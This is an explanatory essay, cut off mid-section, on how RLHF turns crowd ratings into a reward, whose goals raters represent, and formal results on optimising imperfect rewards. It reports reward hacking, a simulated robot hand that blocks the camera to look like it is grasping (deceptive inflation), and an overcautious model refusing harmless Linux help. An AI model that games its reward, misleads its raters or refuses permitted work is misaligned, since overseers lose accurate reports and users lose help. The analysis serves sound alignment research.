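# How generative models trained on crowd feedback depart from the goals of organisations and society

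## How crowd ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a generative model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, on people's judgments of its outputs. Raters compare the model's responses, and a second model learns to predict which response they will prefer. The developer then tunes the first model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. The raters may be crowd workers, contracted specialists or the product's own users. The method became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA among the companies that have used it since.

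RLHF uses raters' approval as a stand-in for goals it does not measure directly. The developer wants a model that is useful and safe, and a company that builds the model into a product wants it to follow the company's rules. The product may also affect people who never use it. A model can therefore please its raters and still serve the developer, the company or these other people badly.

### From comparisons to a reward

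Suppose an insurer licenses a chat model to answer policyholders' questions about claims. Long before that, the developer trained the model, and one of the training prompts came from someone whose cellar had flooded overnight and who wanted to know whether their insurance would pay.

Training on ratings starts from a model that already answers questions in conversational form. To make one, developers take a model that predicts text and train it to imitate written examples of good answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT and set the pattern for later work. The result, before any training with a reward, is called the base model.

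The developer then gives the base model the same prompt several times. The responses differ because the model generates words partly at random. Response A might be a sympathetic assurance that home insurance generally covers water damage, so there is no need to worry. Response B might be an explanation that many policies cover a burst pipe but exclude rising groundwater, followed by a question about where the water came from. A rater reads both and picks the better one, which gives one comparison. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank four to nine responses at a time, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt, and trained their reward model on about 33,000 prompts.

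The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it puts out one number for a response where it used to put out a next word. Its training adjusts the numbers until they predict the raters' choices. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians have used since 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

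Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other. If the rewards are equal, raters should be equally likely to choose either response. If one reward is 2 higher, raters should choose that response about 88% of the time. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change them.

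Suppose 100 raters see the two answers about the cellar, and 73 choose A. Training adjusts the gap r(A) − r(B) to make these choices as probable as possible. They are most probable when the formula gives 0.73, which happens at a gap of ln(73/27), or about 1.

Developers rarely ask 100 people to judge the same pair. Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor judge most comparisons, to save money, so the reward model has to estimate the 73% from many similar pairs in which raters compared a soothing answer with an exact one. These judgements are noisy, since any two of their contractors agreed only about 73% of the time. That agreement rate is different from a 73 to 27 split in preferences, and would correspond to a split of roughly 84 to 16 if every pair divided opinion to the same degree. The resulting reward summarises how often certain kinds of answer win. It does not record why raters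 preferred A, or how much the choice mattered to them.

### Tuning against the reward

In the last step the model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Nobody rates anything here. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for this step carried no human judgments at all, because the reward model had taken the raters' place. The usual objective is

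maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y is a response to it, π is the model in training and π₀ is the base model. E stands for the average over prompts and over the responses that π gives to them. The first term is therefore the average score, the proxy reward: what the training actually pursues, as opposed to the goal behind it.

The second term penalises the tuned model according to how far its distribution of responses has moved from the base model's, as measured by KL divergence. To calculate this, each of the tuned model's responses is given a ratio, its probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the base model, and the logarithms of these ratios are averaged. The result is zero when the two models behave identically. The penalty is there because the reward model learned from responses like the base model's, and its scores are least reliable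 for text unlike anything the raters saw. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the model serves the intended goal less and less.

The letter β stands for optimisation pressure. A large β makes the penalty small and lets training chase the reward; a small β holds the model close to where it began. (Ouyang and colleagues, like Lambert, attach β to the penalty itself, so in their formulas a larger β means less pressure.)

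The objective has an exact solution, which practical training only approximates. The best π gives each response its probability under the base model multiplied by exp(β · r(x, y)), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. In the cellar example, if the base model is equally likely to give A or B, the tuned model at β = 1 favours A by 73 to 27, just as the raters did. At β = 5 it favours A by about 144 to 1, so it almost never gives B, the exact answer, which over a quarter of the raters thought better.

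### Why developers adopted the method

The two older ways to teach a learning system a task were to write a reward function by hand and to supply demonstrations. Christiano and colleagues give the example of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. It is unclear how to write a reward for either task in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well without doing what the designer wanted. Demonstrations fail when people cannot perform the task themselves, such as controlling a machine with many joints unlike those of a human body. Even in these cases, people can often recognise good performance.

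Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The system learned most of the tasks they tried from between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward function. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

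The same reasoning applies to text. Lambert says it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), which mostly catalogues the method's problems, acknowledges this advantage and adds that a learned reward can reduce reward hacking compared with one written by hand. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The reasoning is weaker in the cellar example, however. A rater who could never have drafted either answer can see at once which is kinder and which is easier to read, but will find it harder to judge whether an answer is right about groundwater.

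In early tests, raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

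Most of these figures are ratings. Ouyang and colleagues also tested a second group of raters who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original raters, so the model had learned more than the original contractors' quirks. But both groups came from the same vendors and judged answers by reading them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that RLHF produces what such raters prefer, but weaker evidence about anything they could not see in the text. Scores on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation into English, fell at first, and the team recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training.

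### Who rates now, and what else goes into training

InstructGPT's raters were about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI found through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. According to Lambert, professional workforces still produce the preference data for the most popular language models. A developer agrees detailed instructions with a data company, which organises the raters and delivers comparisons in weekly batches; Lambert treats a contract of around $500,000 as a small one. Work that needs specialists, in mathematics or programming for instance, has to go into the schedule weeks ahead. (Who these people are, and whom they leave out, is a subject for the audits of rater pools.)

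Users also rate outputs, often without thinking of it as work. Chat products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, ChatGPT has at times shown two answers and asked which is better, and the image generator Midjourney offers several pictures and records which one the user picks. Some companies train on these signals, while others use them only to compare versions of a product.

By 2025 and 2026, human comparisons were one of several training signals. Another was AI feedback, in which a model judges responses, usually against written criteria. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. A third signal was rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether code passes its tests. Rubrics fall between AI feedback and these checkable rewards. A rubric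 is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, which a model uses to grade each answer. Rubrics extend training with checkable rewards to questions without a single right answer.

Published recipes show how developers combine these methods. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Tülu 3 on about a million example answers, then on about a million preference pairs, and finally with a short run of reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. For its reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek instead used checkable problems for most of the reinforcement learning, and added reward models trained on general preferences only at the end, to refine the result.

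The developers of the leading commercial models do not disclose how much human rating goes into them. Lambert reports that companies across the industry regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, which suggests that they still rely on it. Human ratings probably matter most where nothing else can settle which answer is better. A program can check whether the insurer's assistant has subtracted the excess from a payout correctly, but not how much comfort it should offer someone with a flooded cellar. Developers use human preferences for questions of that kind.

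### Whose goals are at stake

The insurer now deploys the model, and a policyholder asks it about her own cellar. Five parties have a stake in the reply.

The model keeps the raters' preference for reassuring answers after their work has ended. The raters had never seen this insurer's policy, and Ouyang and colleagues note that their own contractors also could not see the setting in which an answer would appear. The developer wants a model that suits many customers, and it wrote the raters' instructions, but its training signal can still differ from its goals. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user first during training, yet in the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

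The insurer, as the deploying organisation, needs its policy stated correctly. If the policy excludes groundwater and the assistant has told the customer not to worry, the insurer faces a dispute. The user would like good news, but she needs the truth to decide tonight whether to pay for pumps and a plumber. The affected public includes other policyholders, whose premiums pay for claims, and people who deal with the insurer only because a customer of theirs or a neighbour is insured there. They have an interest in fair treatment, which means similar claims should get similar answers, however well or badly the claimant writes. These people don't see the conversation or rate it.

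The interests of raters, organisations and the public often coincide, since a kind and accurate answer would suit all of them. But an organisation's goals can also conflict with the public's. An insurer might be content with an assistant that discourages valid claims, though such an assistant would serve the public worse. Ouyang and colleagues raise a similar case, in which a customer wants a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible. A claim that a model has departed from its intended goal should therefore specify whose goal it was. OpenAI acknowledged that raters, researchers and customers had all shaped the data for InstructGPT, and that this did not guarantee the model would fit the preferences of any broader group.

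Three claims follow from this picture, and they need separate evidence. The first is that human ratings are a limited form of supervision, because raters cannot see or check much of what matters and do not speak for everyone affected. Giving the raters a copy of the policy would partly address this. The second is that optimising a learned reward can itself move a model away from its stakeholders' goals, because training favours responses that score better than they deserve. Better-informed raters would not remove this problem as long as the reward model remained an imperfect copy of their judgment. The third is that composed systems, products made of several models that pass work to one another, can depart further from those goals than any of the models would alone. The insurer, for example, might use one model to read the insurance claim, another to look up the policy and a third to write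 the reply, each with its own training objective.

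## Arguments about whose goals a rating can represent

Even if the raters were careful and the reward model reproduced their judgments perfectly, it would still be unclear whose goals the tuned model served, because a comparison shows which response a rater preferred but not whom the rater was speaking for. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over this, mostly without new data.

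### The operator's goals and society's

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two meanings of AI alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with society's, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor are compensated for them.

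In one hypothetical example, a developer called Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network. The system succeeds but also makes political polarisation much worse, and Mark changes nothing when he learns of this. The system has direct alignment because it does what its operator wants, but it harms society. In another example, a developer called Ted wants a résumé screener free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. The screener still makes biased decisions because it uses names, addresses and colleges that correlate with race. Direct alignment fails because Ted does not get what he wanted, and the rejected applicants are harmed too.

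Korinek and Balwit then change one detail of Mark's story, so that the polarisation dismays him. The software and its effects are the same, but the case is now a failure of direct alignment because Mark gave the system a narrower goal than the one he had. Nobody could tell the two versions apart by inspecting the system alone.

Korinek and Balwit's scheme is hard to apply to ratings because it treats the operator as a single party that creates, runs and controls the system, though they acknowledge that different parties may do these things. In the insurance example, the developer and the insurer are different companies, and the raters belong to neither. If the insurer is content for its assistant to discourage valid claims, it is in the position of the first Mark, and ratings protect claimants only to the extent that raters think of them. A rater who compares two replies to a policyholder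 sees that policyholder's side, but other policyholders appear in neither reply, and hiring more raters to answer the same question would not change that. The developer could tell raters to consider third parties, but some effects are invisible in any single response, as polarisation is in a single recommendation.

A defender of ratings can argue that they don't need to represent society's goals. A restaurant's customer reviews are useful even though they don't enforce the hygiene code. Korinek and Balwit themselves look mainly to governance for social alignment, through laws, social norms, markets and the design of the technology. Their definition also doesn't require a complete ranking of society's preferences. Members of a society may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing how to rank B and C, and theorems on aggregation rule out any general method for completing such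 a ranking. Korinek and Balwit therefore call a system socially aligned if it never contradicts the part on which people do agree. Most societies also permit some harms, such as the harm a company does to a rival by winning its customers. The defence is weaker for new kinds of harm. Korinek and Balwit point out that existing norms may not cover externalities that arise from new AI capabilities, and until somebody writes a rule, the training signal may be the only thing shaping what the model does.

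### What a rater's judgment is for

Developers seldom spell out what they take a rater's judgment to be. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out three possibilities. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to look at. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what some community thinks. Or they may hold authority, so that their verdict, like a legislature's vote, gives the developer a reason to act because of who they are, whether or not it is correct.

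Of the 100 raters, 73 preferred the soothing answer about the flooded cellar. If the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgment, and the designers prefer the exact answer, the 73 are wrong and the designers should overrule them. If the question is whether home insurance covers groundwater, one claims adjuster is better evidence than all 73. If the developer wants to know how the public likes to receive bad news, the split is the finding, and discarding the other 27 would falsify it. If the raters hold authority, the majority may decide, but only if the hundred are a fair sample of the people affected, and a hundred contractors from two data vendors are not.

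Coyne draws out what each purpose requires of the people who run the ratings:

| Purpose of the judgment | Whom to choose | What to ask | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | Error, which designers can check against their own answers |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Usually error; agreement suggests that raters have found the answer |
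| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Part of the result, so keep the proportions |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | A dispute for a fair procedure, such as majority vote, to settle |

Ordinary RLHF has particular trouble representing community views. Even if the reward model preserves the 73 to 27 split, strong optimisation makes the tuned model give the soothing answer almost every time, so its answers no longer reflect the proportions the developer set out to measure.

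Coyne finds examples of all three purposes in published work. He classes InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff in choosing raters. He classes Anthropic's 2022 research on a helpful and harmless assistant as evidence. That team let crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter them by agreement. His example of authority is "jury learning", a technique that models each rater separately and has the practitioner choose which groups' judgments decide the outcome, and in what proportions.

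Problems arise when a pipeline combines conflicting purposes. A developer can't give raters a real say over the product and also dismiss those who disagree with its designers. A team that recruits varied raters to learn about varied harms defeats that purpose if it then averages their answers. Vague instructions cause less obvious problems. OpenAI told its raters to ensure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne observes that a rater could read this as a request to apply company policy, a personal view or community standards. If raters interpret it differently, the reward model learns a blend that represents nobody.

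The mismatch he considers worst concerns responsibility. A company may advertise that experts or the public shaped its model while keeping final control over it. The raters then seem partly to blame for harmful outputs.

Some mixtures are coherent. Designers may want nothing more than to follow the community's standards, in which case raters extend the designers' judgment by reporting on the community. A jury's verdict, to take an example that Coyne borrows from the philosopher David Estlund, can bind people both because the jurors were chosen at random and because juries tend to get things right. (His own advice is to split up the work: designers settle the model's tone, knowledgeable raters check medication doses, a sample of the community judges what is offensive, and a representative body decides whether the model should take sides on a political controversy.)

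A practical developer might argue that an incoherent pipeline can still make a better product, and this seems right. InstructGPT mixed purposes, and raters who had played no part in its training still liked it. Coyne calls the inconsistencies he finds in such projects minor. But a better product does not show that a model reflects human values, because that claim is about whose judgment went into it. Coyne also acknowledges that the advice to split up the work still leaves somebody to decide how much weight to give tone against accuracy.

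The authority account looks the most fragile of the three because it depends on the developer accepting the raters' verdict. Coyne compares this with governments that create independent agencies and then do not interfere with them. But a statute usually protects an agency's independence, while a contract with a data vendor gives raters no such protection, so the developer can collect new ratings and retrain the model.

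### Preferences or standards

In all of Coyne's accounts, developers can keep collecting preferences as long as they are clear about why. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target, however well developers collect them.

One argument is that a preference leaves out the reasons behind it. People construct preferences from values such as kindness or honesty, and different values can lead to the same choice. One rater may pick a soothing answer because it is kind, and another may pick it because it is short, but both choices are recorded as the same comparison. That comparison gives the reward model no basis for choosing between kindness and brevity on a new prompt where a kind answer would have to be long.

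Another argument concerns values that people cannot trade against each other. Someone may have to choose between a democracy in which she risks poverty and a secure country without political freedom, and may find neither option better. That doesn't mean she rates them equal. If she did, adding a small gift of money to one would make her prefer that one, and it may well not. A single reward cannot represent this, because two options with the same reward count as equal and any slight improvement to one makes it the favourite. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to richer representations, such as a separate number for each value or a range instead of a single number, and note that these also have limitations.

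People also adapt their preferences to what is available, including in oppressive or addictive surroundings. A system that serves people's current preferences over a long period may succeed by changing them. This is more of a concern when a product learns for months from the same user's thumbs-up than when a contractor judges one pair of responses.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with standards that suit a system's role and that the people with a stake in it have negotiated and agreed. Their standard for a general assistant is based on the ideal of a good human assistant, who doesn't presume to know what a person wants, helps them understand the options, and leaves hard choices to them. The assistant also respects other people's interests, so it may refuse a request to harm someone. A standard for the insurer's assistant might require it to ask where the water came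 from before it says anything about cover, and to treat similar claims alike. Treating similar claims alike protects policyholders who are not in the conversation, whose interests a comparison of two replies would have left out.

The best defence of ratings comes from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves. They accept that a learned reward can be appropriate for narrow tasks in which people willingly trade one value against another, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. They also observe that raters in RLHF mostly judge whether a response is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than reporting what they want for themselves. A model can therefore learn an approximation of those standards from their ratings. On this reading, developers can keep using the technique but need to describe it differently. The change matters in practice because a developer who treats ratings as evidence about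 a standard has a reason to correct them when they conflict with it. IEAI (2026), the AI ethics institute of the Technical University of Munich, reports that most systems deployed at scale still rest on the assumption that matching people's preferences also means matching their values, but it cites Zhi-Xuan and colleagues for this, so its statement isn't independent confirmation.

Someone also has to write the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society will have to decide collectively what makes a good assistant, but a collective decision needs rules about who takes part and what happens when they disagree. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) makes this objection to a related proposal, that AI systems should follow principles produced by a fair process. He finds it more plausible than the assumption of one correct set of values, but says that it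 moves the problem to defining a fair process. That is arguably still some progress, since courts and parliaments have long experience of running procedures that the losing side accepts. Developers have begun to publish standards for their models and to consult the public about them, which at least allows others to see and dispute their choices.

### Helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as goals

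The standards developers most often gave their raters were helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Researchers at Anthropic proposed them in 2021, partly because they were "simple and memorable". In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) find each standard too vague to guide raters and too narrow to make a system safe.

Raters asked to judge harmlessness choose the less harmful of two responses, and both may be harmful. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so a bad response can score as far above a terrible one as an excellent response does above a good one, and no reward value marks the point at which harm stops. Raters also judge isolated examples, whereas many documented harms arise from how people and institutions use a system.

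Honesty poses a different problem because a rater can tell whether a response sounds suitably unsure but not whether its wording matches the model's actual chance of being right. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues go further, saying that language models lack the capacity for introspection that honest expressions of doubt would require. Their argument assumes this empirical claim, but the limit on what raters can judge does not depend on it.

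The goals also conflict with each other. An assistant that did everything users asked would carry out harmful requests, while an overcautious one might refuse to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. Refusing to tell a story about a transgender person may do harm by implying that the subject is improper. Friendliness can also make a chatbot less honest, because apologising in the first person suggests feelings that, according to Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues, it doesn't have.

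They also ask whose values "human values" are. Raters may come from many countries, but most of their clients are American or at least Western, and raters who depend on the work have an incentive to give the answers they think the client wants. That is what they should do if their job is to extend the designers' judgment, but it ruins the data if the developer wants to learn what people in those countries think.

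Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues want RLHF to be one small part of a wider design effort that also covers the institutions that own and oversee a system and the procedures by which affected people influence it. They also prefer small models with limited purposes. The engineer Nancy Leveson calls the underlying problem the "curse of flexibility", because software can do so many things that nobody manages to say what it should and should not do. Requirements are much easier to write for an assistant that answers only questions about insurance cover than for one that answers anything.

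The critics do not deny that training on feedback has improved language models, and they describe RLHF as a partial and fallible safeguard, but they reject the idea that it is enough. The Anthropic researchers who proposed the three goals had also conceded that the criteria were somewhat subjective and that whoever deployed a system would have to take responsibility for defining them. Vague words can still be useful. Drivers have a legal duty to take reasonable care, and people who could never agree on a definition of it often agree about a particular accident. The comparison favours the critics in one respect, though, because courts publish their reasons and hear appeals, while a rater's click comes with no explanation and no right of appeal.

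Involving more institutions would not remove the need for ratings either. If the insurer, a regulator and a consumer group wrote the assistant's rules together, they would still have to decide how to weigh caution against helpfulness, and someone would still have to read the assistant's replies and judge whether they followed the rules.

### What argument can settle without data

All these authors argue from concepts and other people's research, which is enough to refute an inference. Mark's recommender is a coherent case of a system that satisfies its operator and harms others, so we don't need a survey to see that raters' approval doesn't guarantee a benefit to the public. A survey is also unnecessary for Coyne's point that a developer can't both defer to raters and weed out those who disagree, and for the point that one number can't distinguish equal options from options a person cannot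 compare.

We can't establish by argument alone how often any of this happens or how much it matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, but most questions people ask a chatbot may involve no such dilemma. Coyne suggests that unclear instructions partly explain why raters so often disagree. Researchers could test this by showing several groups of raters the same pairs of responses and changing only the wording of the question, and Coyne calls for work of this kind. We would also need evidence to establish that rules negotiated among stakeholders would produce a better answer about the cellar than ratings do.

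Großmann warns that if people infer misalignment from bad outcomes, they can call almost any failure a departure from what somebody intended. He compares this with negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time. Suppose an insurer's assistant correctly explains that a policy excludes groundwater damage, and the policyholder then hires pumps that turn out to be useless. Her loss doesn't show that the model departed from the insurer's goal or from hers. To show that, an investigator would have to state the goal before looking at the outcome, then measure whether the model met it using something other than the ratings it was trained on.

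## Proofs about optimising an imperfect reward

To prove something about a reward, researchers must first state the intended goal, so they don't have to infer it from a bad outcome. They write the goal as one function, the true reward, and the proxy reward as another, then work out what happens to the true reward when a system maximises the proxy. The conclusions hold only where the assumptions do, and some of the assumptions differ greatly from how developers train chat models.

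### Rewards that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf a system acts. The principal cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the reward. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The system then maximises this proxy reward.

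Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four amounts. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of those amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6.4 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 18.8. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. If the system shifts resources evenly towards those two, the total rises to a peak of 20, when all four attributes are at 5. But further shifts still increase the reward, so the system continues. If no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, a total of 14.1.

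Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute the reward omits ends at its minimum, because the system could otherwise reduce that attribute and use the freed resources to increase one that the reward includes. They also prove that, under two conditions, the principal can end up arbitrarily badly off, whichever attributes the reward includes and whatever algorithm the system uses. First, moving the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, as when each further unit of an attribute adds less and less value relative to the resources it requires. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. In the recommender example, the floor at zero limits the damage.

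The model fits the answers about the flooded cellar only loosely. Raters who can't check a claim about groundwater in effect reward kindness and clarity but not accuracy, yet kindness and accuracy don't obviously draw on the same limited resource. They do sometimes conflict, since a reply can't promise insurance cover and also explain why there may be none.

Two changes to the model remove the guaranteed loss. In the first, the system keeps every attribute that the reward omits constant, so any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain, though it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed. In the second, the principal revises the reward at short intervals, each time including the attributes that matter most in the current state. This guarantees improvement as long as the system changes the world slowly and never destroys resources without any benefit. If it might destroy resources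 this way, switching it off immediately gives the best worst-case outcome. Developers who collect new comparisons between rounds of training do something similar to these revisions, but it helps only if somebody notices which attribute has dropped.

The principal's goal is also the only one that counts here. The total includes community well-being because these designers care about it. If they were as indifferent to it as the first Mark in Korinek and Balwit's example, the same decline would not count as a loss.

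### When one reward can stand in for another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, drop the assumption of scarce resources and ask when it is safe to optimise a proxy reward in place of the true one. A behaviour here is a complete rule for what the system does in each situation, possibly with some randomness. Two rewards are hackable if they rank some pair of behaviours in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, they are unhackable, and a change in behaviour that raises the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

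Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at one point. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and bedroom, this proxy and the owner's true reward are unhackable, because a plan that scores higher on the proxy never leaves fewer rooms clean. The robot may still leave the kitchen dirty. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

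Even the safer proxy, which rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom, fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic one day in ten and otherwise does nothing averages 0.1 on this proxy, while a robot that cleans the kitchen every day averages zero. The owner gets ten times as much value from the second robot, so the proxy ranks the two in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all behaviours, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every behaviour identically or one of them is constant. A behaviour's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward is like a slope over the space of possible behaviours. When two slopes face different ways, some small change in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other. Considering only behaviours that already score well on the proxy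 doesn't help, because small changes in every direction are still possible. If the system can choose only from a finite list of behaviours, some useful unhackable proxy always exists, but the proof constructs it from the true reward, which the developer doesn't have.

The theorem also implies that if an insurer and its policyholders rank even one pair of behaviours differently, any reward that distinguishes between behaviours at all is hackable for at least one of them.

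This is a strict standard, as Skalse and colleagues admit. A proxy counts as hackable if a bad pair of behaviours exists, whether or not training would find it. The definition even counts harmless pairs. A robot that neglected the dishes and solved climate change would score badly on a dishwashing reward and very well on the true one, but nobody expects dishwashing training to produce such a robot. Skalse and colleagues also noted that, with some care, developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. They advise using a learned reward to train a system under controlled conditions, and checking the system before deploying it.

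*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a later definition that is closer to what a developer would want to know. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under the system's original behaviour, and counts reward hacking only when optimisation leaves the system worse than it was at the start. If the goal is correct answers, a chat model that gives fewer correct answers about cellars than the base model is reward hacking, but one that improves less than it could have is not. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this less strict definition to prove a guarantee for rewards corrected by its own method.

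### Errors that the KL penalty cannot contain

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies when the KL penalty limits the damage from errors in the reward. In the paper, the proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the real value of a response and X is the error in its score.

The effect of optimising an imperfect reward depends on how quickly large errors in the reward become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises. City populations are roughly heavy-tailed, so one city can be far larger than all the others. Human heights have a light tail, so nobody is ten times as tall as average.

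If the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model, so the KL penalty does nothing to discourage exploiting those errors. Suppose the probability that a response's error exceeds t is 1/t². A tuned model could behave like the base model 99% of the time and give a response with an error above 1,000 the other 1%. Its average reward would rise by roughly ten or more, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. If it instead gave a response with an error above a million once in 100,000 times, the reward would rise as much and the divergence would fall to about 0.00015. In both cases, the real value of the model's answers would stay about the same, because nearly all of them would be ordinary.

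If the probability of an error above t is exp(−t), a light tail, both strategies have a KL divergence of about 10, because they rely on responses that are very improbable under the base model.

Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the real value of the best model's responses grows without limit as β increases. A high score then usually reflects some real quality. For example, if V and X follow normal distributions with the same spread, a response that scores ten points above average gets, on average, five of those points from real value.

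To find out which case applies, they examined two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. A model that used the highest-scoring string in 1% of its answers would gain less than 0.03 points of reward, at a KL divergence of about 13. This is only indirect evidence of light tails, because they measured the tail of the whole score, not of the error. The reward models were also small, and the result may not carry over to others.

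Independence is the more doubtful assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems not to hold in practice. Being soothing earns the answer about the cellar too high a score and also makes it less accurate. The negative result also does not show that training would find the responses with enormous errors, and a developer can rule out the problem by capping the reward. Kwa and colleagues conclude only that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

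### What raters cannot see

A reward can be wrong because raters cannot see the task properly. In 2017 OpenAI researchers used human comparisons to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. As Skalse and colleagues recount, the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object. It appeared to raters to be grasping the object, so it earned the reward without doing the task.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that raters infer what probably happened from what they can observe, and compare outcomes by how good they are under that belief. RLHF then learns how good an outcome appears to the rater (the apparent reward) instead of how good it is (the true reward). The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent reward exceeds the true reward, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls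 short. Each error is zero otherwise.

Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to some reference behaviour, which in their main result is the best behaviour by the true reward:

- **Deceptive inflation** means that the system has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and a higher apparent reward.
- **Overjustification** means that it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but a lower true reward. It spends too much on showing that it did well.

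The robot hand is an example of deceptive inflation. Suppose a real grasp is worth one point and an honest attempt, made in full view of the rater, succeeds 60% of the time. The true and apparent rewards for an honest attempt are then both 0.6. Covering the object has a true reward of 0, but if the rater is 90% confident that it is a grasp, its apparent reward is 0.9. RLHF therefore teaches the robot to cover the object. "Deceptive" here means that training rewards the robot for giving the rater a false belief, whether or not the robot intends anything.

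To illustrate overjustification, Lang and colleagues describe a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could report last week's work in fifteen minutes. If the student spends the whole hour reporting, the adviser ends up better informed, but they have no time to discuss what to do next.

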